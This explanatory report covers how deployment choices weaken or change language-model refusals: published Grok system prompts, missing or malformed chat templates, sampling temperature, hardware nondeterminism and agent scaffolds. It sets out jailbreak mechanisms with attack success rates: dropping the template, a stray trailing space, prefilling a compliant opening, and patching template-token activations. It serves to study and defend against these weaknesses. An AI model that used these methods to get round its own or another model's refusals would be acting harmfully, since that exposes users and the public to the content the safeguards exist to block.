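xAI keeps its prompts in a public repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The files are mostly in Jinja, the language of chat templates, according to xAI's page there. By November 2025 the collection covered Grok 3, Grok 4, the X account, a feature that explains posts, and text that xAI puts in front of requests from outside developers. That list comes from Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of a nonprofit's comparison of AI companies.

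Publishing the instructions lets outsiders read what xAI says it tells the model, see when it edits a file and compare the versions. This is how people could see the "politically incorrect" directive in July. Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* discusses Grok's child-safety rules, which xAI had published on GitHub and last updated two months earlier. The rules prohibited sexual exploitation but also told the model to "assume good intent" when users asked for images of young women. Reporters could criticize this instruction without access to the model, but they could not tell from the text how much it had affected Grok's output.

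But the repository would not have exposed the cause of the July failure. Willison searched its history for the line about offending politically correct people and found that it had never been there. xAI was updating the files by hand, and Willison recommended that it publish each new prompt automatically on deployment. That would keep the public copy current, but it might still have missed the July instructions, because other code added them. A Jinja file can also have blanks that software fills in for each conversation. To check which instructions the model received, an outsider would need the full text sent to it for a particular reply, including everything other programs had added.

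Other companies' disclosures also have gaps. Anthropic publishes system prompts for its Claude chatbot, but Willison found that the public version left out the descriptions of Claude's tools. An earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute comparison, from July 2025, noted this omission and found no disclosure for OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's most advanced systems.

Production prompts can also contain facts as well as rules of conduct. In August 2026, Willison (2026) quoted a passage from the prompt for Claude Opus 5 about a suspension and export controls that came after the model's training data ended. Without that passage, the same weights might produce answers denying that the suspension had happened. A deployer who leaves out a developer's prompt can therefore lose facts along with safety instructions.

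### The same risk with downloaded weights

Grok was a hosted service in 2025, so xAI controlled both the weights and everything around them. With an open-weight model, whoever runs the weights can decide the system prompt, as the Future of Life Institute noted in its July comparison. A business that downloads such a model takes over managing the instructions around it, which by xAI's account failed twice with Grok. Checking the weights would not reveal an old instruction added by forgotten code.

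Unlike its critics, Grok's developer can run the missing experiment. It can keep the weights and sampling settings fixed, send the same requests with and without its system prompt, and publish both sets of results. Röttger and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues both did this with Llama 2. A developer could include the comparison in its system card, the safety report that often accompanies a new model, so that readers would know how much of a product's safety score depended on the prompt. However, xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 in 2026 with no system card or safety benchmarks, Forkast reported, so there was no official baseline for measuring the effect of a changed prompt.

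The requests in such a test need to resemble real use. According to xAI, the July instructions did the most harm in threads that already contained extremist posts. A list of single harmful questions, without a preceding thread, could easily have missed this. The test also needs enough requests. If a bad instruction spoiled one reply in a hundred, a test of 100 independent conversations would have a 37% chance of finding nothing wrong, and it would take about 300 conversations to reduce that chance to 5%.

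X's users effectively did this testing for xAI, in public and within hours. A company running a private chatbot can't count on that, so it needs to run its own tests whenever the prompt or the surrounding code changes, even if the model stays the same.

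## What happens when the chat template is missing or wrong

Both Grok failures came from text that, by xAI's account, should never have reached the model. Deployers can also make mistakes by leaving text out or putting the wrong markers around it. Many inference engines offer a text-completion interface alongside the chat interface. The text-completion interface applies no template, so a developer who calls it by mistake sends the user's message without one. A developer who swaps the model in an existing product may keep the old model's template, and a handwritten template may end in a stray space.

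Lin and colleagues discovered the effect of that space through their own mistake in a different experiment on Vicuna-7B. They describe the error as easy for an engineer to make and hard to catch, particularly in a long template. The space also raised the attack success rate for two somewhat larger models, from 1% to 72% for Vicuna-13B and from 12% to 93% for Guanaco-13B, while Llama 2 13B stayed at 0%. Mistral-7B's score on school mathematics fell only slightly, so a deployer who tested answer quality but not refusals would probably not have noticed the problem.

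Llama 2's resistance probably comes from its training. Without the stray space, it begins every reply with a space, so a space in that position is familiar input. To test this, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna-7B on the same 1,000 ordinary instructions, but put a space in front of each example for one copy. The stray space then had an attack success rate of 23% on that copy and 99% on the other. Other punctuation marks still worked on the copy trained with spaces, so the training had mostly protected it against one specific error.

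### Leaving out the system prompt or the formatting

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) measured what happens when larger parts of the packaging are missing. It uses 440 unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories, ranging from harassment and fraud to unqualified medical and legal advice. A reply counts as compliant if it gives substantial help with the request, even if it also apologizes, and nonsense counts as a refusal.

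Their main tests mostly used each model's proper template and no system prompt. For five models, they also tried a system prompt stressing safety and helpfulness, one stressing only helpfulness, and input without the template's formatting tokens. The table gives the share of requests each model complied with.

| Model | Proper template, no system prompt | Safety and helpfulness prompt | Helpfulness prompt | Formatting tokens removed |
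|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | 9% | 11% | 22% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | 19% | 34% | 33% |
| Llama 2 7B | 14% | 2% | 10% | 44% |
| Llama 2 70B | 12% | 4% | 7% | 28% |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | 11% | 15% | 26% |

Adding either system prompt lowered compliance in every model, by 2 to 16 points. The prompt that mentioned safety usually lowered it more, but surprisingly, a prompt about helpfulness alone halved Llama 3 8B's compliance rate. Xie and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps any system prompt makes the input look more like the conversations in the model's safety training, but that is a guess. Whatever the reason, a deployer who accidentally drops a system prompt can weaken refusals even if the prompt never mentioned safety.

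Removing the formatting tokens raised compliance by 8 points for Gemma, 15 for the larger Llama 2 and 30 for the smaller one. Compliance hardly changed for the two Llama 3 models, and the 70B model's two-point fall could easily be chance.

### The same omission as an attack

*ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024; presented at AAAI 2025) examines what a malicious user could gain by ignoring the template. Its results also apply to deployment errors, because the model receives the same input whether someone omits the template deliberately or by accident.

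They sent all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench to each model and used two graders. One was a search for refusal phrases, like the one Lin and colleagues used. The other was Llama Guard 2, a Meta model trained to flag unsafe content. These are the attack success rates according to Llama Guard 2:

| Model | Own template | No template | ChatML template | Vicuna template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7% | 40.4% | 37.9% | (own) |
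| Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 55.6% | 9.0% | 4.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 76.9% | (own) | 77.7% |

The table includes GPT-3.5 because Microsoft's Azure service let customers write the whole prompt, including the markers. OpenAI's own interface did not, so its customers could not have made this mistake.

Removing the template made every model less safe, but the effect of a wrong template varied. The two Llama models refused almost as reliably with another model's template as with their own, and Mistral's model refused more often. Jiang and colleagues conclude that safety training can transfer between templates. It did not transfer for GPT-3.5, which was as unsafe with Vicuna's template as with none. Vicuna was nearly as unsafe with ChatML.

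The attack success rate was 37.9% for Vicuna and 3.3% for Llama 2's chat model. The tokenizer can't explain this difference, so it must come from how Vicuna's developers and Meta trained the two models. None of the four open models has ChatML's markers in its vocabulary, so their tokenizers break each marker into ordinary fragments. Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of the original Llama 2 and has the same tokenizer as Llama 2's chat model, so both received identical fragments.

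Jiang and colleagues also calculated how much more likely a specific harmful reply became without the template. For a sequence of ten tokens, the probability rose by a factor of about $10^{10}$, averaged over 50 requests. A tenfold rise at each token would be enough to produce that factor. An average of ratios can also depend heavily on a few extreme cases.

The paper's other family of attacks inserts the opening words of a compliant reply where the model's answer should begin. It worked on all eight models tested.

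### Why the two studies disagree about Llama

Llama 3 8B did not change in Xie and colleagues' test, but it had the largest rise of any open model in Jiang and colleagues' test. Llama 2 7B had the largest rise in Xie and colleagues' test and the smallest in Jiang and colleagues'. Both groups tested the same versions of these models, so the results probably differ because of the requests, the graders or the exact change to the prompt.

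AdvBench consists of plainly harmful instructions, and both Llama models refused nearly all of them when the template was right. SORRY-Bench also includes many borderline topics, such as legal advice, that most models will discuss. This difference explains why the starting rates are higher on SORRY-Bench, but not why Llama 3 stayed at 22%. Hate speech and crime account for 24 of the 44 categories. If removing the formatting had made Llama 3 comply with half of the requests in those categories, its overall rate should have risen by about 20 points.

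The graders are a more serious problem. Xie and colleagues compared automatic graders with human labels using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 100 perfect agreement. Their own grader, a small Mistral model fine-tuned on human judgments, scored 81.0. Llama Guard 2 scored 40.8 and a search for refusal phrases scored 37.4. Jiang and colleagues relied on these two types of grader. Llama Guard 2 missed nearly half of the compliant replies and wrongly flagged about 14% of the refusals.

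Those scores may be harsh, since Xie and colleagues measured them on replies to their own requests, and their own grader had been trained on examples of such replies. Even so, a 14% error rate on refusals can't turn a true attack success rate of zero into a measured 50%. Replies to a prompt with no template might be misgraded more often, because a model that gets raw text may continue or repeat the harmful request instead of answering it. The choice of grader can also change the result a lot. For Vicuna without a template, the word search gave an attack success rate of 90.6%, more than twice Llama Guard 2's figure. But Llama Guard 2 graded both Llama models, so its errors could have reversed their order only if they were far more common on one model than on the other.

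The most likely explanation is that the two groups removed different things. Llama 3's template contains the ordinary words "user" and "assistant" with special markers around them. Llama 2's template has markers around the instruction but no role names. Jiang and colleagues removed everything, including the role names. Xie and colleagues say they removed the formatting tokens and give one of Llama 3's markers as an example, but they don't say whether the role names stayed. If the role names stayed, Llama 3 still had a sign that the assistant's turn came next, while Llama 2 had none.

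Jiang and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. ChatML and Vicuna's template both name the speakers in plain words, and Llama 3 complied at most 1.5% of the time with either. Almost any format that shows whose turn it is may be enough to keep compliance low. To check this, someone would have to run both versions of the removal on the same requests with the same grader.

Until then, neither study is a good reason to call one generation of Llama more robust than the other. Together they show that removing the formatting can badly weaken refusals, and that a good score with the proper template doesn't predict by how much. Llama 2 and Llama 3 both scored 0.0% on AdvBench with the template, but their scores were almost 40 points apart without it.

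### The cost of training against bad formats

Jiang and colleagues tried to fix the weakness in Vicuna with adversarial training, fine-tuning it to refuse harmful requests in altered formats. They trained on 60% of the AdvBench requests and tested on the rest. After 20 passes through the training data, the model gave no harmful replies to the test requests, either without a template or with ChatML.

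Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction following scored out of ten, fell from 6.28 to 6.02. Jiang and colleagues call this a significant loss. By their comparison, Vicuna dropped from about the level of Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model to below the 7-billion-parameter one.

However, it is hard to measure how much this training reduces the model's usefulness. Further runs mixed ordinary questions into the training data and varied the proportions and the number of passes. Their MT-Bench scores ranged from 5.26 to 6.36, a spread between training recipes much larger than the drop of 0.26. One of these models scored higher than the original Vicuna but still gave harmful replies to a third of the requests under ChatML, and none of them combined a good MT-Bench score with full protection. MT-Bench also doesn't test for needless refusals, which are an obvious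 risk when a model trains on so many refusals.

Self-Reminder, the safety reminder placed around the user's message, needs no training. It cut the attack success rate on Vicuna from 40.4% to 16.3% without a template, and from 37.9% to 2.7% under ChatML. It also lowered the MT-Bench score to 6.07, almost as much as the training did. A deployer is better off using the right template, which doesn't have this drawback, but a reminder could limit the damage if the template later breaks.

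### Where a model settles whether to refuse

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that a few formatting tokens matter so much because whether a model refuses is largely determined at the template tokens between the user's request and the reply. Llama 3 has five of these: the end-of-turn marker, the word "assistant" with a marker on each side, and a blank line.

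When a model processes a token, it can use earlier tokens but not later ones, so tokens before the request hold no information about it. The template tokens after the request are the first that can hold a summary of the whole request, and they are in the same place in every conversation. Safety training could easily teach a model to rely on that summary. Leong and colleagues looked for this reliance in six chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families.

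A model has hundreds of components called attention heads, each of which divides its attention among the earlier tokens in shares that add up to 1. Leong and colleagues first paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same length and recorded how each head divided its attention just before the reply began. With harmful requests, attention tended to shift from the request to the template. One head in Llama 3 8B, for instance, focused on the word "tea" in a harmless request, but on the template's word "assistant" when the request was harmful.

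Llama 2 fits this pattern less well. Averaged over its heads, the share of attention on the request fell by 0.178 when the request was harmful, but the template's share rose by only 0.025. Most of the rest went to the first token of the input. Leong and colleagues think that heads attending to this token are mostly idle, and they treat the case as a supplement to their theory, though a skeptic could fairly call it an exception.

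Attention shows where the heads were reading, but not whether it made any difference to the answer. To test that, Leong and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state during one run with the same part from another run. The steps were:

1. Run the model on a harmful request and on its harmless partner, and save what the attention heads read from each token.
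2. Run the harmful request again, but give the heads the harmless version of what they read from the template tokens. Leave everything else alone.
3. Do the same for the tokens of the request, with the template tokens left alone.
4. Compare how far each replacement moves the model toward complying.

To measure compliance, they used a score $m$ computed from the model's final internal state, which distinguished harmful from harmless inputs with 98.7% accuracy. The effect of a replacement is then the share of the gap it closes:

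$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{harmful}}}{m_{\text{harmless}} - m_{\text{harmful}}}$$

An effect of 0 means the replacement changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means the harmful request looks just like the harmless one. Replacing the template information in a few important heads had a large effect. Replacing the request information had much less effect in most of the models, even across many heads.

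This is much better evidence than the attention patterns, because it comes from an intervention. The information at the template tokens came from the request, so the experiment shows the route that information takes to the decision, not that the model ignores the request.

The score is also only a stand-in for real replies, so Leong and colleagues kept the harmless template information in place while the models wrote full answers to harmful requests from HarmBench. They graded the answers with the detector from SORRY-Bench. The models complied about as often as they did under three specialized jailbreak methods, or more often. The difference was especially large for the two Llama 3 models, which had resisted those methods best. This intervention requires access to a model's internals, so an ordinary mistake would not reproduce it.

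Ordinary jailbreaks also seem to act on the template tokens. In Llama 3 8B, the internal signal of harmfulness at these tokens stayed low during successful attacks, while in failed attacks it started low and rose sharply in the middle layers.

None of these experiments removed the template, so applying their results to missing templates is an inference. If a model normally gathers evidence about a request at the template's tokens, then without them it can't do so in the usual place. This would explain Llama 3's 50% without a template. It could also explain why other templates worked so well, if the model can use their tokens for the same purpose. In a small case study on Gemma 2 2B, Leong and colleagues found that a closing quotation mark after the request could carry the harmfulness signal much as the template does. This is only one example, but it suggests that the exact tokens are not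 essential.

*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) tested which weights produce refusals by copying weights from safety-trained models into versions without safety training. Refusals carried over mainly with the MLP layers, which process each token separately, and much less with the attention layers, which move information between tokens. This result can be consistent with the account above, even though the two seem to conflict. Leong and colleagues studied the tokens at which refusals are produced, and the MLP layers could have much of their effect at the template tokens.

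Leong and colleagues also propose continuing to check for harm after the reply has begun. They took the internal signal of harmfulness from the template tokens and found that it could also identify harmful text in the reply. Their method monitors this signal as the model writes and, when it crosses a threshold, strengthens it to trigger a refusal. This lowered the success rate of PAIR, an attack that uses another language model to rewrite the request, from 94.3% to 11.9% for Gemma 2 9B and from 56.6% to 16.2% for Llama 3 8B. The success rates of two other attacks fell to 5.7% or less on both models.

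The paper describes the method as a proof of concept because it leaves the model's reliance on the template in place. The results cover jailbreaks with the template intact, so it is unclear how well the method would work without one. The paper also doesn't report how often the model refuses needlessly, which a deployer would need to know before using the method.

### Do newer models still depend on the template?

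Most of the models above date from 2023 and 2024. The problem still appears in tests published in 2026, including in models that reason at length before they answer.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models with 7 and 14 billion parameters in *DeShortcut-Align*. After safety training, the models had nearly perfect scores on standard tests, but the scores fell consistently when the researchers removed the template and kept the request the same. Apparently the models still depended on a few markers, even though reasoning first gave them plenty of room to notice that a request was harmful.

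Liu and colleagues also tracked the problem during reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. In about the first 40 steps, the safety reward rose quickly and so did the gap between results with and without the template. From about step 40 to step 100, the gap narrowed, but the model refused more and more harmless requests. After that, the reward was so near its maximum that the model had little left to learn from. They think the model learned two shortcuts in turn, first linking the template to refusing and then linking alarming words to refusing. The curves are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

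Their remedy trains the model to give the same safe answer when it cannot see the template. In the supervised part of the training, the quantity to reduce is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(y \mid X) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(y \mid X_{\text{cf}})$$

where $y$ is the safe answer, $X$ is the normal input, and $X_{\text{cf}}$ is the same input with the model's attention to the template tokens blocked. Each term measures how badly the model predicts the safe answer, and $\alpha$ sets how much the blocked version counts. The full method also adds harmless requests that contain alarming words. It reduced the loss of safety without the template by up to 72% and needless refusals by more than 58%, and it preserved reasoning ability better than standard safety training did. That is a more encouraging result than Vicuna's adversarial training, but even in the best case more than a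 quarter of the loss remained.

*On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) tested four existing methods for restoring refusals after fine-tuning has damaged them. It found, on three models, that the restored refusals can depend on using the same template as the repair. A deployer could therefore fix a model, confirm the fix with one template and lose it by switching to another. The paper's own method uses the original safety-trained model as a teacher, on the grounds that this model's tendency to refuse is largely independent of the template. That is hard to reconcile with Llama 3's 50% in *ChatBug*, unless the tendency persists when the template is changed but not when it is left out.

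Liu and colleagues studied models far smaller than the largest open-weight models, so their results do not show how much the largest models depend on their templates. A deployer can test this by sending the same harmful requests with the correct template and with the template errors that its own software could plausibly make. The test should run through the real application, because a test that formats prompts separately could pass even if the application formats them differently.

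## Temperature and random seeds: refusals that change between runs

Even when a model receives exactly the right text, it can refuse a harmful request on one run and answer it on the next, mostly because the inference engine draws each token at random. The sampling settings ($d$ in the earlier notation) control how often it picks unlikely tokens.

### Temperature and top-p

For every token in its vocabulary, a model computes a raw score called a logit. The engine turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

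$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $\tau$ is the temperature. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between the logits, and a high one shrinks them.

Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a harmful answer, and that the refusal token's logit is higher by 3. At temperature $\tau$, the other token's probability is then $1/(1+e^{3/\tau})$. The engine draws it about 0.2% of the time at temperature 0.5, 4.7% at temperature 1 and 18% at temperature 2. At temperature 0, engines pick the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

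Regenerating a reply gives the model another chance to produce a harmful one. With a 4.7% chance on each draw, a user who generates ten replies has about a 38% chance that at least one starts with the harmful answer.

Top-p drops the least likely tokens before the draw, which can rule out the harmful opening. With a top-p of 0.9, this happens at temperature 1, because the refusing token has 95% of the probability and so passes the 90% threshold alone. At temperature 2 it has only 82%, so both tokens stay in. The protection disappears at a temperature of about 1.4, assuming the engine applies temperature before top-p, as most do. A related setting, top-k, keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens.

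The random seed is the number that starts the engine's random number generator. With the same seed and exactly the same probabilities, the engine should make the same draws.

### Where the settings come from

Developers usually store their recommended settings in a file called generation_config.json, next to the weights. According to Hugging Face's *Generation* documentation, if the file leaves a value out, Hugging Face's library uses a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 1.0 (which removes nothing) and a top-k of 50. Modular's documentation says that its inference engine uses values from the user's request first, then the model's file, then the engine's defaults. An operator using vLLM can ignore the model's file, load a different one, or change a single value and keep the rest.

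A repackager who forgets to include this file could therefore make a model less safe. In the two-token example, the harmful opening appears 4.7% of the time with Hugging Face's fallback values, but never with the temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.9 that *Mood Matters* (2026) lists for Llama 3.

Recommended temperatures also differ between models. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested each open model with its default settings, which meant 0.6 for one version of Qwen3-Next and 1.1 for Seed-OSS-36B. That reflects how people use the models, but a difference in their scores could come partly from the temperature. (Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, limits this problem by fixing some sampling values itself.)

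### How often the decision changes

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much refusals vary in four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model responded 20 times to each of 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, which produced 70,080 replies in all. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

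Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 replies. The next table gives the share of prompts whose label changed between seeds with the temperature held fixed.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
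| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Larsen turned off top-p and top-k, so the model could sample even very unlikely tokens. A deployer who keeps Llama's recommended top-p of 0.9 would probably see fewer changes between runs.

To describe how consistent a model is on one prompt, Larsen defines a Safety Stability Index, which is the share of replies that have the most common label:

$$\text{SSI} = \frac{\max(n_{\text{refuse}},\ n_{\text{partial}},\ n_{\text{comply}})}{20}$$

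One request for harmful instructions got 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones. The largest group has 9 replies, so the index is 9/20, or 0.45. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8. Between 6.7% and 12.0% of prompts were unstable, depending on the model. The index measures consistency, not safety, so a model that complied all 20 times would score 1.

The unstable prompts were mostly not the most dangerous ones. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found that 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. Copyright requests may well be unstable because it is unclear whether quoting a long passage from a novel counts as harm. These percentages are best read as a ranking, since they imply 132 unstable prompts for copyright, hacking and misinformation alone, more than the paper's highest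 total for any model (about 125). Still, the headline figure of 18% to 28% probably overstates how often these models switch between refusing and complying when a request is about something like a weapon.

The measured share of prompts with changing labels also depends on the grader. Larsen had a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, label the replies from two of the four models. The two graders gave the same label 89.1% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 (where 1 is perfect agreement). Many of the disagreements were over whether a cautious reply was a refusal or a partial answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts with changing labels was 27.3% with Claude as the grader and 32% with Llama. When only replies on which both graders agreed were counted, the average share for the two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%.

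When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average across the four models fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The lower figure may be the most useful for a deployer who mainly worries about full compliance.

### Less consistent, but also less compliant

In Larsen's results, the models were least consistent in their decisions at temperature 1.0, but they also complied least often there, in 3.0% of replies. The paper's other label counts imply an average of about 6% over all four temperatures. Someone who looked only at average compliance could misread this as evidence that a higher temperature makes a model safer.

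Larsen suggests instead that the models write less coherently at high temperatures, so more replies fail to engage with the request. The grader had no label for incoherent replies and may have counted them as refusals. This explanation is plausible, but Larsen did not measure coherence.

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) measured degenerate text at temperatures from 1.0 to 2.0. In a pilot with Llama 3.1 8B and its recommended top-p, their detector flagged 70.5% of replies as degenerate at temperature 1.5 and 99.97% at temperature 2.0. Lin and colleagues' search for refusal phrases would score nearly all of that text as harmful, while a grader like Larsen's might score much of it as safe.

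They therefore switched Llama to a sampling method that stays coherent at high temperatures, and they counted nonsense separately for every model. They took the prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding, drew ten replies to each, and measured the share of prompts with at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal. For Llama 3.1 8B, this share was 3% at temperature 1.0, 6% at 1.5 and 16% at 2.0. For Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, it was 17%, 26% and 38%. The share rose with temperature in all seven models they tested. Excluding nonsense, higher temperatures clearly weaken refusals, although a reply that does not refuse is not always harmful.

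Larsen's highest temperature was 1.0, where these models usually still write readable text, so incoherence may not explain the whole drop in compliance. Randomness can also turn compliance into refusal. If a model answers a copyright request every time at temperature 0, a higher temperature can only add refusals and partial answers. With enough such requests in the test, average compliance could fall even if the model refused dangerous requests less reliably. Compliance figures broken down by temperature and type of request would show whether this happened.

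### Why temperature 0 is not a complete fix

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, yet 5% to 12% of Larsen's prompts still changed label at temperature 0. Some of these changes came from the grader, Claude, which ran at its default temperature of 1.0 and sometimes gave different labels to identical text. Qwen2.5 gave five identical replies to each of 154 prompts, and Claude labeled 9 of those sets inconsistently, so at least 9 of Qwen2.5's 81 label changes at temperature 0 were grading noise.

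But the text of the replies also varied. Llama 3.1 8B produced identical text with all five seeds for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen2.5 did so for only 17.6%.

The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the order changes on a busy server. The server groups requests into batches, and its low-level programs (kernels) split up the additions differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, so a user can send the same request twice and get different logits. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the response may differ.

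Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the test used kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. These kernels were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate test with a smaller model.

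Hardware has similar effects. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 setups was about 9 percentage points on a short mathematics contest and about 1 point on a longer mathematics test. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers almost eliminated the variation but required more memory and computation. Reasoning models were the most affected, because they write thousands of tokens and the top candidates for the next token are often nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues did not test refusals, but a model that reasons for a long time before deciding whether to refuse would have more chances to reach a different decision.

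These rounding errors change the probabilities themselves, so they can also affect replies above temperature 0 (*Beyond Reproducibility*, 2026). At those temperatures, though, random sampling probably hides most of the effect.

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) looked at refusals directly and found a much smaller problem than Larsen's figures suggest. In tests of three small models at temperature 0, changing the batch size altered 0.51% of the labels on safety prompts. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent changes and judged 17 to be real. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. That lowers the estimate to about 0.16%, though this figure depends on one person's reading.

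Across 15 models, the automatically counted rate of label changes ranged from zero to 2.39%, and about two thirds of the changes were from compliance to refusal. The best warning sign was how often a model's text changed at all with batch size. Kernels whose results don't depend on batch size also prevented label changes here, producing none among 55 cases that had looked sensitive, while the standard software reproduced 22.

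The two studies counted different things. Larsen compared five replies per prompt, used a partial category that makes borderline judgments more likely, and included many copyright requests. Kadadekar compared pairs of conditions and checked the suspicious ones by hand. So real changes caused by hardware or server load are probably rare for most small models, and much of Larsen's 5% to 12% probably comes from wording changes near the border between two labels. Neither study covers very large models. A deployer who tests on an idle server at night may be testing different batch sizes from those users get during the day.

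### Keeping refusals at high temperatures

Lowering the temperature is the simplest way to make refusals more consistent, and Larsen recommends it where safety matters most. It doesn't help with a harmful request that the model answers under greedy decoding, because at a low temperature the model would answer that request nearly every time. It also makes the output less varied, which is a drawback for fiction or brainstorming.

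Howard and colleagues propose using greedy decoding only for refusals. Their method, refusal-gated decoding, works as follows:

1. The engine processes the prompt and starts a greedy reply.
2. After each of the first few tokens, it compares the text with a list of ways in which that model begins a refusal.
3. If the text no longer fits any of them, the engine throws it away and starts again from the prompt at the chosen high temperature.
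4. If the text still fits, the engine continues with greedy decoding and returns the finished refusal.

The engine discards the trial text, so a request that passes the gate gets the same range of replies as it would without the gate. The list of refusal phrases combines common ones with others learned from each model's own replies.

The tests covered seven models with up to 27 billion parameters, 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts, and ten seeds at each temperature. At temperature 2.0, ordinary sampling kept 91.9% of the refusals that the models gave under greedy decoding, and the gate raised this to 98.3%. These are the results for four of the models on the largest group of prompts, from a collection called WildJailbreak:

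| Model | Temperature 1.0, ordinary | Temperature 1.0, gated | Temperature 2.0, ordinary | Temperature 2.0, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.50% | 99.04% | 92.11% | 98.54% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.17% | 96.45% | 90.69% | 95.22% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 96.51% | 98.30% | 93.04% | 97.46% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 94.54% | 96.76% | 83.98% | 96.14% |

At temperature 1.0 the gain is only about one or two points, so a deployer who stays near the usual settings has less reason to use the gate. It helps more against repeated attempts. At temperature 2.0, the gate cut the share of refused prompts that got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten tries from 14.5–38.2%, depending on the model, to 1.5–11.9%.

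The gate is also fast. It added 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time for requests that the model went on to answer, whereas writing a full greedy reply first nearly doubled it. A second version uses the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt and often skips the trial reply, which cuts the added time to 0.5% or less. That state predicted refusals very accurately in all seven models, which fits Leong and colleagues' finding that whether a model refuses is largely determined at the template tokens before the reply.

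Refusal-gated decoding preserves whatever the model would do at temperature 0, including its needless refusals. It can also miss refusals with unusual openings, as it did with about 20% of Qwen2.5's refusals, although the model still refused most of those prompts when the engine sampled a new reply. The researchers turned reasoning off in the models that have it. A reasoning model normally writes its reasoning first, so the gate would have to wait until the answer begins, and by then the random draws in the reasoning may already have affected whether the model refuses.

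## Agent scaffolds: a test of six models

Most of the tests so far sent a model one message and graded one reply. Many products put the model inside a scaffold, which is software that calls the model several times, passes text from one call to the next and may give it tools. A scaffold leaves the weights unchanged but controls what text the model receives in each call, so it can change the model's behavior, as a template or system prompt can.

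*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models with three scaffolds and four sets of safety questions. On average, two of the scaffolds made almost no difference. The third made the models look considerably less safe, but part of that drop came from how it handled multiple-choice questions.

### The experiment

Every model answered the same questions in four setups:

- direct: a single call, with the benchmark's instructions as the system prompt and the question as the user's message
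- ReAct: a loop of up to five rounds in which the model writes a thought, takes an action and reads the result, using a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of its own prompt
- multi-agent: the model answers, a second copy checks the answer for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and the first copy may revise it once
- map-reduce: one call splits the question into sub-questions, separate "worker" calls answer them, and a final call combines their answers

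The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. The questions came from four benchmarks, each with its own idea of a safe answer:

- BBQ (800 questions) tests for social bias with short passages about people from different groups. Some passages contain the answer. Others don't, and the safe answer is then that nobody can tell.
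- TruthfulQA (817 questions) covers popular misconceptions, and the safe answer is the true one.
- A sycophancy test (500 questions) asks for an opinion after the user has made their own views clear. The safe answer is the one that resists this pressure.
- XSTest and OR-Bench (500 requests) supply 375 harmless requests that the model should answer and 125 unsafe ones that it should refuse.

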